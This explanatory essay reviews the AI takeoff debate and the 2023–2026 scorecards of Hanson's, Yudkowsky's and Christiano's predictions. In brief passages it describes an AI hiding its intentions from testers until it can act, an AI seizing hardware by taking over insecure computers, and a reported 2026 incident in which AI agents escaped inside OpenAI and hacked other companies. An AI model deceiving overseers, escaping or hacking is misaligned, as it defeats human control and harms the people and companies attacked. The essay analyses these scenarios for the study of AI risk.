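# Retrospective verdicts on the AI takeoff debate, 2023 to 2026

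## What the two sides predicted

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect a takeoff have long disagreed about its shape. Gradualists expect slightly weaker AI to have large effects before powerful AI arrives, with no sharp break from earlier trends. Proponents of the discontinuity view expect ability or impact to jump sharply at some threshold, making earlier trends a poor guide to what follows. Between 2023 and 2026, several researchers published scorecards judging whose past predictions had held up better, and the scorecards conflict. Evaluating them requires knowing what people had predicted beforehand, mostly in 2008, 2018 and 2021.

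The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), explained why takeoff speed matters. If takeoff is gradual, people will notice it before it becomes dangerous. They can test systems a little below human level and involve governments, although no single actor will control the outcome. If takeoff is sudden, most experts may still think transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives. People would need to finish the safety work beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever owns the first such AI would control what happens next.

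### The 2008 debate over FOOM

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in a book.

Yudkowsky expected a fast, local rise in AI ability through self-improvement, which he called FOOM. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" meant that the rise would happen inside one AI while the rest of the world stayed more or less where it was. The AI would become far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology. An AI with Einstein's intelligence but no robot hands would not meet this description.

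Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI able to rewrite its own thinking algorithms would get better at finding further improvements with each one it made. Humans have greatly improved their knowledge and tools, but the brain doing the improving has stayed about the same. He compared the difference to spending or reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, total returns grow in a straight line, y = m·t, where m is the yearly payment and t is time. If the owner reinvests it, growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, so dy/dt = m·y, where m is now the rate of return, and the solution is the exponential curve y = e^(m·t).

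Yudkowsky did not think simple equations could describe a self-improving AI. He thought a chain of self-improvements would either die out or explode. In one of his examples of dying out, an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, is run on itself and gains perhaps 50% in speed once, then nothing more. In another, EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, improved for a while and then stalled. Self-improvement would proceed at a pace humans could comfortably follow only if diminishing returns set in at exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

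Feedback by itself gives no reason to expect a takeoff within weeks, because the rate m can take any value, and at 3% a year the reinvested bond is just ordinary economic growth. Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a fast one. Evolution had reached the human brain without any visible slowdown, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, so large gains in ability apparently do not need large increases in hardware. An AI might also seize a lot of hardware at once by taking over badly defended computers on the internet, which he compared to adding uranium to a pile that cannot quite sustain a chain reaction. But he conceded that no available mathematics could predict the path, and he stuck to the qualitative forecast.

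Hanson objected mostly to the word "local". He asked who would invest in an imaginary company, UberTool, that planned to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements secret, and expand suddenly once it could dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

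Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because better tools did not change the brains of the people using them. The two men came close to identifying their central disagreement in this exchange. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as quality that depends on a few crucial design choices, and conditions that hold the leader back, such as leaks that let rivals copy its work. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list, added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and said he focused mostly on that.

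Hanson also had a historical argument, which he restated in 2013 in *Foom Debate, Again*. He counted only three events in the last few million years that suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of the world's overall capacities: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors had come and gone without doing so. The three events seemed to him to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and the gains had spread more equally each time. He called this a weak prior, and three cases are few, but it left him sceptical that one new factor, an AI's ability to redesign its own mind, would be enough to produce FOOM. In 2008 he had guessed that the scenario needed about 60 doublings of one AI's capability within roughly a week, or about one every three hours.

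Hanson still thought another rapid jump in growth was possible, and he expected it to come from emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains. In *Setting The Stage* (2008) he gave under a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. That gap is smaller than the tone of the debate might suggest, and both figures concern hand-coded AI, which hardly resembles the trained neural networks that came later.

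### Christiano's doubling test

Machine learning moved much faster than brain emulation, and the gradualist side found a new spokesman in Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. His 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" replaced the vague word "slow" with a test. A slow takeoff is one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. (He expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, too.)

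The name "slow takeoff" is misleading. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so a slow takeoff includes a period in which the world economy grows more than six times as fast as it does today. That period could begin next year or next century, because "slow" refers to the takeoff's speed, not its date.

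The test reflected Christiano's expectation that people would have very powerful AI before anyone had incredibly powerful AI. The earlier AI would be too weak to make the economy grow 100% in a year, but strong enough for, say, 50%. He expected the gap between the two stages to last years, rather than months or decades. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed, and in which people were probably already alarmed. He thought the other side was planning for a world that looked much like 2018, except that one project was about to gain a decisive advantage.

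This is why he said that a slow takeoff means more impact, sooner. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, the years just before it are already extraordinary in a slow takeoff but look fairly normal in a fast one. At any date before 2040, AI has therefore changed more in the slow case. Yudkowsky later called this framing disingenuous because it holds the date of superintelligence fixed, and that date is in dispute. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect a later one, so they may be predicting large effects later than their opponents do. Both men have a point, because the original argument counts back from superintelligence while Yudkowsky's counts forward from the present.

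Christiano's case for a slow takeoff has two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so it tends to come first. The second is that a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as large an effect. He thought the history of technology strongly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He answered Yudkowsky's argument from feedback in the same way, saying that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped things up.

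The best counterargument he knew was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two species have similar brains, yet only humans have built spaceships. If the last AI before the powerful kind is like a chimpanzee, it will not transform anything. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities were still available, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness. Alexander compared evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but a firm that cared about profit would have had one all along.

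Christiano was quite unsure of his predictions. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

### The exchange of 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line in a chat channel, and the two then discussed it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript that November.

Yudkowsky mostly granted the first premise. He said people would always be able to point to some earlier system as a forerunner afterwards, and perhaps GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would turn out to be one. But he rejected the step from similar technology to similar impact. One hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, there was a precursor that almost could. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, contained little that was new in AI, yet it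 broke the trend in Go performance. No earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and chimpanzees, though similar to humans, never got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

The same reasoning applies to the smoothest curves in machine learning. A language model's loss roughly measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text, and loss falls quite regularly as developers train larger models on more data. If Yudkowsky is right, this regularity is weak evidence about when a model will first be able to do something that changes the world. Alexander offered a toy version in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. The two years contain the same amount of progress on the right scale, but people may find that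 scale only in hindsight.

Yudkowsky had further reasons to expect that economic statistics would give little warning. He argued that regulators can keep useful AI out of the economy for years, just as bureaucracy delays vaccines that scientists can already design in a day. He also argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to behave well and wait until it can hide everything before it acts. In his main scenario, world output therefore keeps growing at about 5% a year, with no period of wild growth, until everybody dies within seconds. On those terms, he said, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first. The two sides therefore do disagree about the doubling test, but if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to record the result.

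They made some progress on chimpanzees. Yudkowsky agreed that AI should develop somewhat differently from the way animals evolved, because developers are deliberately aiming at general ability. He also agreed that systems such as GPT-3 had a broad, shallow competence that no animal has. But he thought human evolution had shown that a small change of design can open up a huge range of abilities at once, and that nothing prevents AI developers from stumbling on such a change before the shallower systems have had time to double the economy. He had earlier made a similar point by placing the village idiot and Einstein close together on the full scale of minds. Alexander tried a deliberately strained calculation. Humans and chimpanzees split about 7 million years ago, and animals have been evolving for some 500 million years. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from the 1950s, is about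 one year. A chimpanzee-level AI could hardly double world output in that year, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test.

Yudkowsky's examples show that nearly identical technologies can have wildly different effects, which refutes the view that smooth impact is certain. They do not show how often this happens. Christiano's gradualist claim was that impact is usually smooth, and by leaving a third of his probability for the alternative, he had already allowed for a fair number of exceptions. Both sides could keep adding analogies indefinitely, and Alexander, who enjoyed them, came to think that the chimpanzee comparison should carry little weight.

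Christiano wanted forecasts that the two could compare before the end. Yudkowsky was reluctant to supply them because both men expected something like business as usual for a good while. Yudkowsky expected that period to end in a sharp break, while Christiano expected smooth growth that would eventually become overwhelming. Both would forecast the next few years by extending the current trend, so they would mostly agree. This is a fair account of the difficulty, but if two views lead to the same near-term predictions, neither gains much over the other when they come true. The two men eventually settled on one bet, about olympiad mathematics.

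### Four questions inside one word

Much of the confusion comes from the word "takeoff" itself, which people use for at least four different questions.

Neither the doubling test nor the definition of FOOM specifies when takeoff will happen, and Yudkowsky said explicitly in 2008 that he was giving no timeframe. Someone can expect FOOM in fifty years or a slow takeoff in five, so the surprisingly early arrival of capable AI does not in itself support either side.

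People in the debate use the same labels for different takeoff speeds. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists the durations that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his book *Superintelligence*: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. A five-year takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition but could easily pass Christiano's test for slow.

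AI progress can be very fast without any jumps, or slow, with long flat stretches between jumps, so CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats speed and continuity as separate topics in its textbook. Smoothness also depends on what one measures. Loss, test scores, revenue and world output could each follow a differently shaped curve in the same year, and most of Yudkowsky's argument in 2021 was about the gap between loss and world output.

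Hanson's question was how concentrated the takeoff would be, and it is the one most easily overlooked. A dozen companies could make a jump in the same month if they all learned the same trick, and one company could pull steadily ahead over ten years without any jump. Hanson and Christiano are both gradualists, but evidence that a single firm had left its rivals behind would hurt Hanson's position much more than Christiano's.

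### How an observation moves the odds

Scoring these predictions means deciding how much a given event favours one view over the other. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event under one view divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the old odds between the two views by this ratio gives the new odds.

Someone who starts where Christiano did, at two thirds for the gradualist view and one third for the discontinuity view, has odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the gradualist view. Suppose AI progress then stays on its earlier trend for a year, and that this had a probability of 90% under the gradualist view and 80% under the discontinuity view (the numbers are invented). The second figure is high because even people who expect a jump do not expect one every year. Multiplying the odds by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, gives 2.25 to 1, so confidence in the gradualist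 view rises from 67% to 69%. If progress had instead broken sharply from trend, the multiplier would have been 0.1 / 0.2, or one half, and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 1, which is 50% confidence.

The answer depends heavily on the 80% figure. Someone who thinks an uneventful year had only a 40% chance under the discontinuity view will compute a ratio of 2.25 from the same year and end up at 82%. Yudkowsky never gave such a probability for most of what happened next, so the people who later scored him had to supply the numbers themselves.

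## The published verdicts and what each one scored

At least seven published verdicts bear on the takeoff debate, and they assess quite different things. The most itemised is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that goes through the 2008 debate claim by claim. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own near-future scenario against events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) did the same for eighteen months of forecasts by experts, the public and himself. The other four appeared on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the debate takes place.

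| Who judged, and when | What they scored | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | His own debate with Hanson | Whose general picture fits later history | Yudkowsky ahead |
| *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 2023 | The same debate, 2008 to 2013 | Whose view would have left a believer less surprised | Hanson a little ahead |
| Gietelink Oldenziel, mid-2020s | Early forecasts of when powerful AI would come | Who foresaw the present pace, and for the right reasons | A rapid takeoff is under way, and two early forecasters saw it coming |
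| A LessWrong commenter, 2025 | The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano | A partial re-reading | Christiano "mildly better", but Yudkowsky won the olympiad bet |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Their scenario AI 2027 | Speed of progress relative to the scenario | About 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% |
| A LessWrong contributor, spring 2026 | Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply | Whose claims fit the AI of 2026 | Christiano ahead |
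| Todd, October 2026 | Numerical forecasts of AI progress | Forecast compared with outcome | Almost everyone expected too little |

Both verdicts that compare Christiano with Yudkowsky favour Christiano. The two that compare Hanson with Yudkowsky are split, and Yudkowsky wrote one of them. The other three are mostly about how fast AI has progressed, and none favours either the gradualists or their opponents.

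### Hanson against Yudkowsky, claim by claim

Anyone grading a public figure can make the record look good or bad by choosing which predictions to count. To limit this, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* takes every claim from one source, the roughly 700 pages of the collected debate, which include a live debate from 2011 and summaries that the two men wrote later. A debate also supplies a baseline, because each man's record can be judged against the other's.

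The author kept only claims that the following fifteen years had brought strong evidence for or against, and preferred claims that the text makes more than once. The author then gave each point to the man whose view made that evidence less surprising, which amounts to a likelihood ratio without numbers. The author admitted to skimming some parts and thought the most likely mistake was missing an important claim.

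Five of the seven claims seemed easy to judge. Yudkowsky won the first, which concerned Cyc, a long-running project to build an AI by typing in a huge database of logically connected facts. Hanson admired Cyc because its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky proposed testing such systems by replacing every English name in them with a random string and seeing what they could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, while Cyc would keep a little logic and perhaps the ability to count. Cyc still has customers, but language models now do better than it at almost everything, and Hanson had partly conceded by 2011.

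Yudkowsky also won a smaller point. Hanson had thought brain emulations were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first, and emulations look about as distant as they did in 2008. The author gave this little weight because both men had been very unsure of the dates.

Hanson won the other three. Two of them concern whether AI projects can borrow from one another. This matters because a project whose gains do not spread may pull far ahead of the others. In 2008 every research group had its own design, and Yudkowsky expected the barriers to borrowing to last. He argued that even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts when they first saw an apple, and would in effect think in different languages from then on. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then settle on one.

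AI researchers did settle first on neural networks and then largely on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Engineers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. They can merge two image generators fine-tuned from the same original by averaging their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. A single improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text.

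Hanson's third win was about computing power. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and guessed that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996. If so, an AI in a basement could improve enormously without buying anything, and nobody outside would notice. Hanson thought that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. Deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image classifier whose size was made possible by graphics chips. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months.

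### The two claims that were hard to call

The first of the harder claims is about content (the knowledge human civilisation has accumulated) as opposed to architecture (the design of the mind that uses it). Hanson thought that if a few humans with improved brains were left in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had more content. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans' architecture had let them overtake animals that had a head start of millions of years.

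In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without training on human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view, since centuries of human Go knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

The scorecard slightly favored Hanson. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a game with hidden information and far messier rules, needed human games to get started. More importantly, developers trained GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, on a large share of everything people have written. The technical paper on Google's PaLM 2, a rival model, listed 18 authors for data, more than for architecture. But the scorecard said the point held only if language models mattered more for general intelligence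 than AlphaGo Zero, and called that a real uncertainty.

This item looks a little different in late 2026. In 2023, one reader agreed that content favoured Hanson, partly on the grounds that AI relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly produced no new knowledge. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. The systems still began with human writing, so that part of the argument supports Hanson, but the claim that AI stays close to what humans already know no longer holds.

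The second hard claim is that a simple design will generalise widely. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing something like this in the debate, using the example that humans can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". The author searched the whole text for "car", "automobile" and "cortex", and could not find the argument. The closest match was a disagreement about how many insights AI still needed to reach human level. Yudkowsky thought it was about ten, and possibly only one or two, while Hanson expected progress to need thousands of small ones.

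If the question is whether progress came from many small improvements, the author gave the point to Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 through a hundred small things. If the question is whether the winning design would be simple, the point goes to Yudkowsky, because a language model is mostly one large transformer. The debate does not clearly support either reading.

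Overall, the author found Hanson's record a little better. A reasonable person could arrive at anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how much weight they gave each topic. A draw requires putting a lot of weight on Cyc, and the author thought computing power mattered at least somewhat more. The author also concluded that Hanson's method had worked better. Hanson had relied on ideas from economics that had already predicted other things, while Yudkowsky had reasoned from evolution and skull sizes.

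The score of three to two overstates Hanson's lead because his two points about sharing are nearly the same prediction, and both come true if designs converge. None of the seven claims directly tests FOOM. Sharing bears on whether one project will pull ahead, and hardware bears on whether an AI can improve overnight in secret. Someone could grant Hanson every claim and still expect a sharp jump, as long as several companies make it at about the same time.

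### What readers disputed

Readers objected most to the item on sharing knowledge, which several would have scored in Yudkowsky's favor. Averaging the weights of two networks works only if they started from the same initial weights and shared the early part of their training. If two language models train separately and one learns a fact that the other never sees, there is no easy way to copy that fact across without more training. One reader was struck that AI developers mostly train each new system without reusing the old one. This is what one would expect on Yudkowsky's view, and it is surprising on Hanson's.

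Others defended the original call, pointing out that hobbyists were improving small models by training them on GPT-4's answers, and that researchers had joined finished language models to finished image models. Both camps have a case because they mean different things by sharing. Designs, techniques and data spread easily between AI projects, while the knowledge inside a trained network spreads much less easily. The easier kind of sharing probably matters more for Hanson's question about whether rivals can keep up. However, Yudkowsky was talking about AIs trading with each other. Human engineers had been doing all the sharing, and the author conceded that no AI in 2023 was independent enough to try trading.

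In response to the item on computing power, readers considered whether sending modern AI chips back to 2008 would have helped more than sending back only the papers that explain transformers. One reader thought the papers would have helped more, since nobody in 2008 had methods that could use so many chips. Another pointed out that training a model takes enormous computing power but running it does not, so a laptop can run a decent one. The reply was that such small models were much dumber than GPT-4 and did not go on learning, and that a 2023 laptop is more powerful than a 2008 desktop.

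Yudkowsky may still be right about what a sufficiently good programmer could fit on an old computer, since nobody can run the time-travel experiment that would test it. But he also forecast where progress would come from, and there he badly underrated hardware, even if algorithms and hardware have contributed equally.

A deeper objection concerns what Hanson meant. One reader thought his view implied that deep learning could hardly work at all, because he expected each skill to need its own careful engineering. His favourite example of content was Cyc, into which people typed facts by hand, whereas GPT-4 learned its content from raw text with one general method. Hanson gets credit for GPT-4 only if "content" is interpreted generously. The scorecard uses that interpretation, though it also marks him down for Cyc. A less generous scorer could treat Cyc as the clearest statement of his view,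 and Hanson would then come out well behind.

Other readers favored Yudkowsky. One thought he had made a few major mistakes, such as dismissing large, crude neural networks, but that his arguments could otherwise be repaired, and this reader could not see how to defend Hanson's. A later reviewer suggested that if people still argue over whether a prediction came true after its time has passed, it may have been astrology all along. That criticism is too harsh for the claims about Cyc and hardware, which had fairly clear outcomes, but it fits the claim about simple designs rather well.

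### Yudkowsky's verdict on himself

Yudkowsky had given his own verdict in late 2021, while discussing the exchange with Christiano. He said he had come off better than Hanson "compared to the way that history went". He thought that AlphaGo and AlphaZero, a successor that learned without human games, went against what Hanson's view had implied. He also thought Hanson would not have expected GPT-3, because Hanson believed that AI would need separate training for many separate domains. GPT-3 was simpler and generalised more widely than Yudkowsky had expected, so reality was even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's was.

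This last argument has some merit, because a forecaster who is wrong about an event can still deserve credit for being less wrong than a rival. If Yudkowsky's view implied a 10% chance of something like GPT-3 and Hanson's implied 2% (these numbers are also invented), both would be surprised, but the event would favour Yudkowsky by 5 to 1. But neither man wrote down such numbers, and the 2023 scorecard found little evidence in the debate that Yudkowsky had made the prediction clearly.

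AlphaGo is similarly difficult to score. Yudkowsky has said that he would not have predicted it and that he lost money betting against the speed of its improvement, so it counts in his favour only if Hanson's view made it even less likely. Yudkowsky warned that gradualists can always find some smooth curve afterwards and say they were never surprised. He was right to worry about that, but someone can just as easily claim afterwards that he had a simple, general design in mind.

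Christiano responded at the time by asking for bets. He argued that if Yudkowsky thought events kept surprising gradualists, Yudkowsky should be able to name a measurable trend and give it a higher chance of breaking than gradualists would.

Even Yudkowsky's critics have been reluctant to defend all of Hanson's position. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum granted that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and had overrated the need for many separate modules, but still thought his emphasis on computing power and data was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with a few deep insights and mid-2000s computers. That seems about right, since Yudkowsky was more accurate about how general a simple AI could be, and Hanson about what it would take to build one.

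### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Verdicts on the 2021 exchange have been brief and more favorable to Christiano, the gradualist. In a 2025 discussion of how well an old graph of AI passing human intelligence had aged, a commenter reread part of the transcript and thought Christiano looked "mildly better". He had predicted larger effects, revenue and investment before human-level AI, and smoother improvement in coding. He has since pressed the first of these points himself. The commenter added in an aside that they thought he had been wrong about the chip maker Nvidia.

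The same commenter found the comparison hard because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions. The commenter then added in an edit that Yudkowsky had won the olympiad bet, which came in a part the commenter had not yet reread. The verdict is therefore a quick impression of half a document, but it shows how a person can credit Yudkowsky with winning the only formal bet and still judge that Christiano did better overall.

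In spring 2026, a LessWrong contributor published a longer comparison of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect that building powerful AI would kill everyone, and Christiano's reply a week later. The contributor still agreed with most of the list but thought that the four years of progress since then fit Christiano's views better. Christiano had expected AI to learn from large numbers of short tasks and to speed up work such as programming well before it could do a whole research project alone, and AI had developed much like that. Yudkowsky had warned of sudden gains in ability, but the contributor saw only steady improvement. Many of the list's warnings concerned "sufficiently powerful" AI without specifying how powerful, so evidence from current models could hardly refute them.

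One reader replied that AI's ability can rise by the same amount every month while danger stays near zero, until AI can deceive its testers or escape. The step that crosses this threshold may be no larger than the one before, so even a decade of small, regular steps could be weak evidence that the next one is safe. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's point in 2021 that similar technologies can have very different effects.

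Yudkowsky's side tends to describe recent events in these terms. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post for the book of that name, recounts how Anthropic "stumbled upon" hacking ability on the level of a nation state. It also recounts how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. These events are alarming, but they do little to show which view is right unless someone shows that the underlying abilities jumped, because gradualists also expect many alarming events before the end.

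### Faster than expected, but was it smooth?

The remaining verdicts are about pace. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another LessWrong contributor, wrote that a rapid takeoff is already under way and may well end in superintelligence by 2030. He knew of only two people who had foreseen it long in advance, the roboticist Hans Moravec and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Both had given fairly precise dates, and Moravec had understood very early how much computing power would matter. Gietelink Oldenziel also gave Yudkowsky a lot of credit for expecting AI within a lifetime when nearly all experts dismissed the idea.

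He did not conclude that people should have believed Moravec and Legg at the time, because dozens of forecasters turn out wrong for each one who turns out right. By "rapid" he meant years, not the weeks or hours of FOOM, so his verdict supports the discontinuity view less than it may seem to. A takeoff that ends in 2030 would be very fast by the standards of economic history but still far too slow for the scenario Hanson was attacking.

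Lifland and Kokotajlo measured pace more exactly, using AI 2027, a scenario they helped write in 2025. It described AI progress through the end of 2027 and included many checkable figures. For each figure they calculated a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast. The combined result was about 0.65 in February 2026, and new data had raised it to about 0.75 by July. They got the February result by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead would already have given 0.75.

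In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of that speed, that progress would last from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. This calculation lengthens the timetable by about half but keeps events in the same order, and a sudden jump would still be a jump, only later and slightly less steep. A pace of 65% therefore means that the scenario was somewhat too fast, but it doesn't measure whether progress came in leaps.

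Todd found that almost every other group had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

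Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had expected it to reach 97% in 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% a year earlier. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

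None of this shows whether progress was smooth, because a forecast of this kind predicts only one score on one date. Suppose AI scores 10% on a test and a forecaster expects 20% a year later, but it actually scores 70%. The score may have risen five points every month, or it may have stayed at 10% for fifty weeks and then jumped. The forecast is off by 50 points either way, but only the jump would badly surprise a gradualist.

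Todd's explanation of his errors mostly suggests the first. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new trend. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though it is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the same percentage-point gain each year will find steady doublings shocking, even though the trend hasn't changed. A gradualist still has to explain the 2024 speed-up, which was a change in the trend.

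The choice of scale can also make the same progress look gradual or abrupt. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. That is a little more than one doubling of the score, but more than four doublings of the odds of solving a given problem, which rose from 2:3 to nearly 16:1. Neither scale is wrong, and a test capped at 100% will distort any trend near the top.

Christiano said in 2021 that Yudkowsky generally expected powerful AI too soon, but the faster progress of the last few years has favoured Yudkowsky on timing, even if Christiano was right that the path would be smooth. Faster progress may also be making a slow takeoff less likely by Christiano's own doubling test, since it leaves less time for weaker AI to double the economy before superintelligence arrives. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP so far, as most forecasters expected.

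Christiano seems to have moved in that direction. A commenter who had recently spoken with him reported in spring 2026 that he now gave a slow takeoff, by his own test, only a 40% chance, down from about two thirds in 2018. In a November interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He may therefore turn out to be wrong by his own test, even though reviewers have favored his gradualist view and progress followed the smooth curves he expected for years.

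## Revenue and investment as evidence for a gradual takeoff

Christiano thinks that AI revenue has supported his view of a gradual takeoff for years and that his opponents have been slow to admit it. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, he put numbers on this complaint and said Yudkowsky had frustrated him most. Readers can use those numbers to work out how much evidence there was in 2023 and how much more has come in since.

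### From revenue to odds

Most people in the debate expect economic growth to become explosive eventually, so Christiano asked how much money general AI systems would be making just before that. If takeoff is slow, he expected them to be making tens of trillions of dollars a year, so that full automation of the economy would look like a natural extension of the earlier trend. If takeoff is fast, they would be making less, but he didn't know how much less. He allowed anything from $10 million a year, which he associated with ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, which is just short of a slow takeoff.

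He then spread the probability evenly over this range on a log scale, so that every tenfold increase is equally likely to contain the explosion. There are six tenfold increases between $10 million and $10 trillion, so under the fast view the explosion has a one in six chance of coming during each.

Christiano guessed that large, general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps up from the bottom. Under the fast view, there was a two in three chance that revenue would reach $1 billion before the explosion. Under the slow view, this was practically certain. Dividing 1 by 2/3 gives a likelihood ratio of 3/2 in favour of slow takeoff.

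At $100 billion, revenue has climbed four of the six steps. Under the fast view, the chance of getting that far was one in three, so the ratio is 3. This includes the earlier 3/2, so the climb from $1 billion to $100 billion contributes a factor of 2. For revenue of R dollars a year, the ratio is 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R), where 13 is the base-10 log of $10 trillion.

Someone who started with Christiano's odds of 2 to 1 for slow takeoff (67%) would move to 3 to 1 (75%) after the first billion and 6 to 1 (86%) after the first hundred billion. Someone who started at 10% would reach only 25% after both updates.

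Until an explosion happens, this argument can only favour slow takeoff. Christiano admitted this and thought it was unavoidable. If Alice thinks the world will end at noon and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment before noon, every minute that passes without the world ending makes Bob's view less likely. A commenter agreed with the factor of about 1.5 but pointed out that it also favours people who think human-level AI is impossible, since they didn't expect an explosion by 2023 either.

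### Byrnes and the half-life of tritium

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, rejected this procedure. By a fast takeoff he meant that less than two years would pass between people widely knowing how artificial general intelligence (AGI) works and AGI changing everything. He thought of AGI as the ability to figure out things one doesn't yet know how to do, and he didn't think language models were even an early form of it. His belief about the speed of takeoff therefore didn't lead him to any prediction about how much money language models would make, and Christiano had supplied a distribution that Byrnes had never endorsed.

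Byrnes compared this to using the law of conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law doesn't predict a half-life. He thought it would be silly to claim that it implicitly predicts one between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, with the probability spread evenly on a log scale, and then to think less of the law when physicists measure the real figure. Physicists use conservation of energy to find the total energy of the decay products, and other facts about nuclei to find the half-life. Byrnes could likewise forecast AI revenue from his other beliefs, such as what the systems could do and how big the markets were. He didn't count the lack of a revenue prediction against fast takeoff, just as he didn't count it against plate tectonics.

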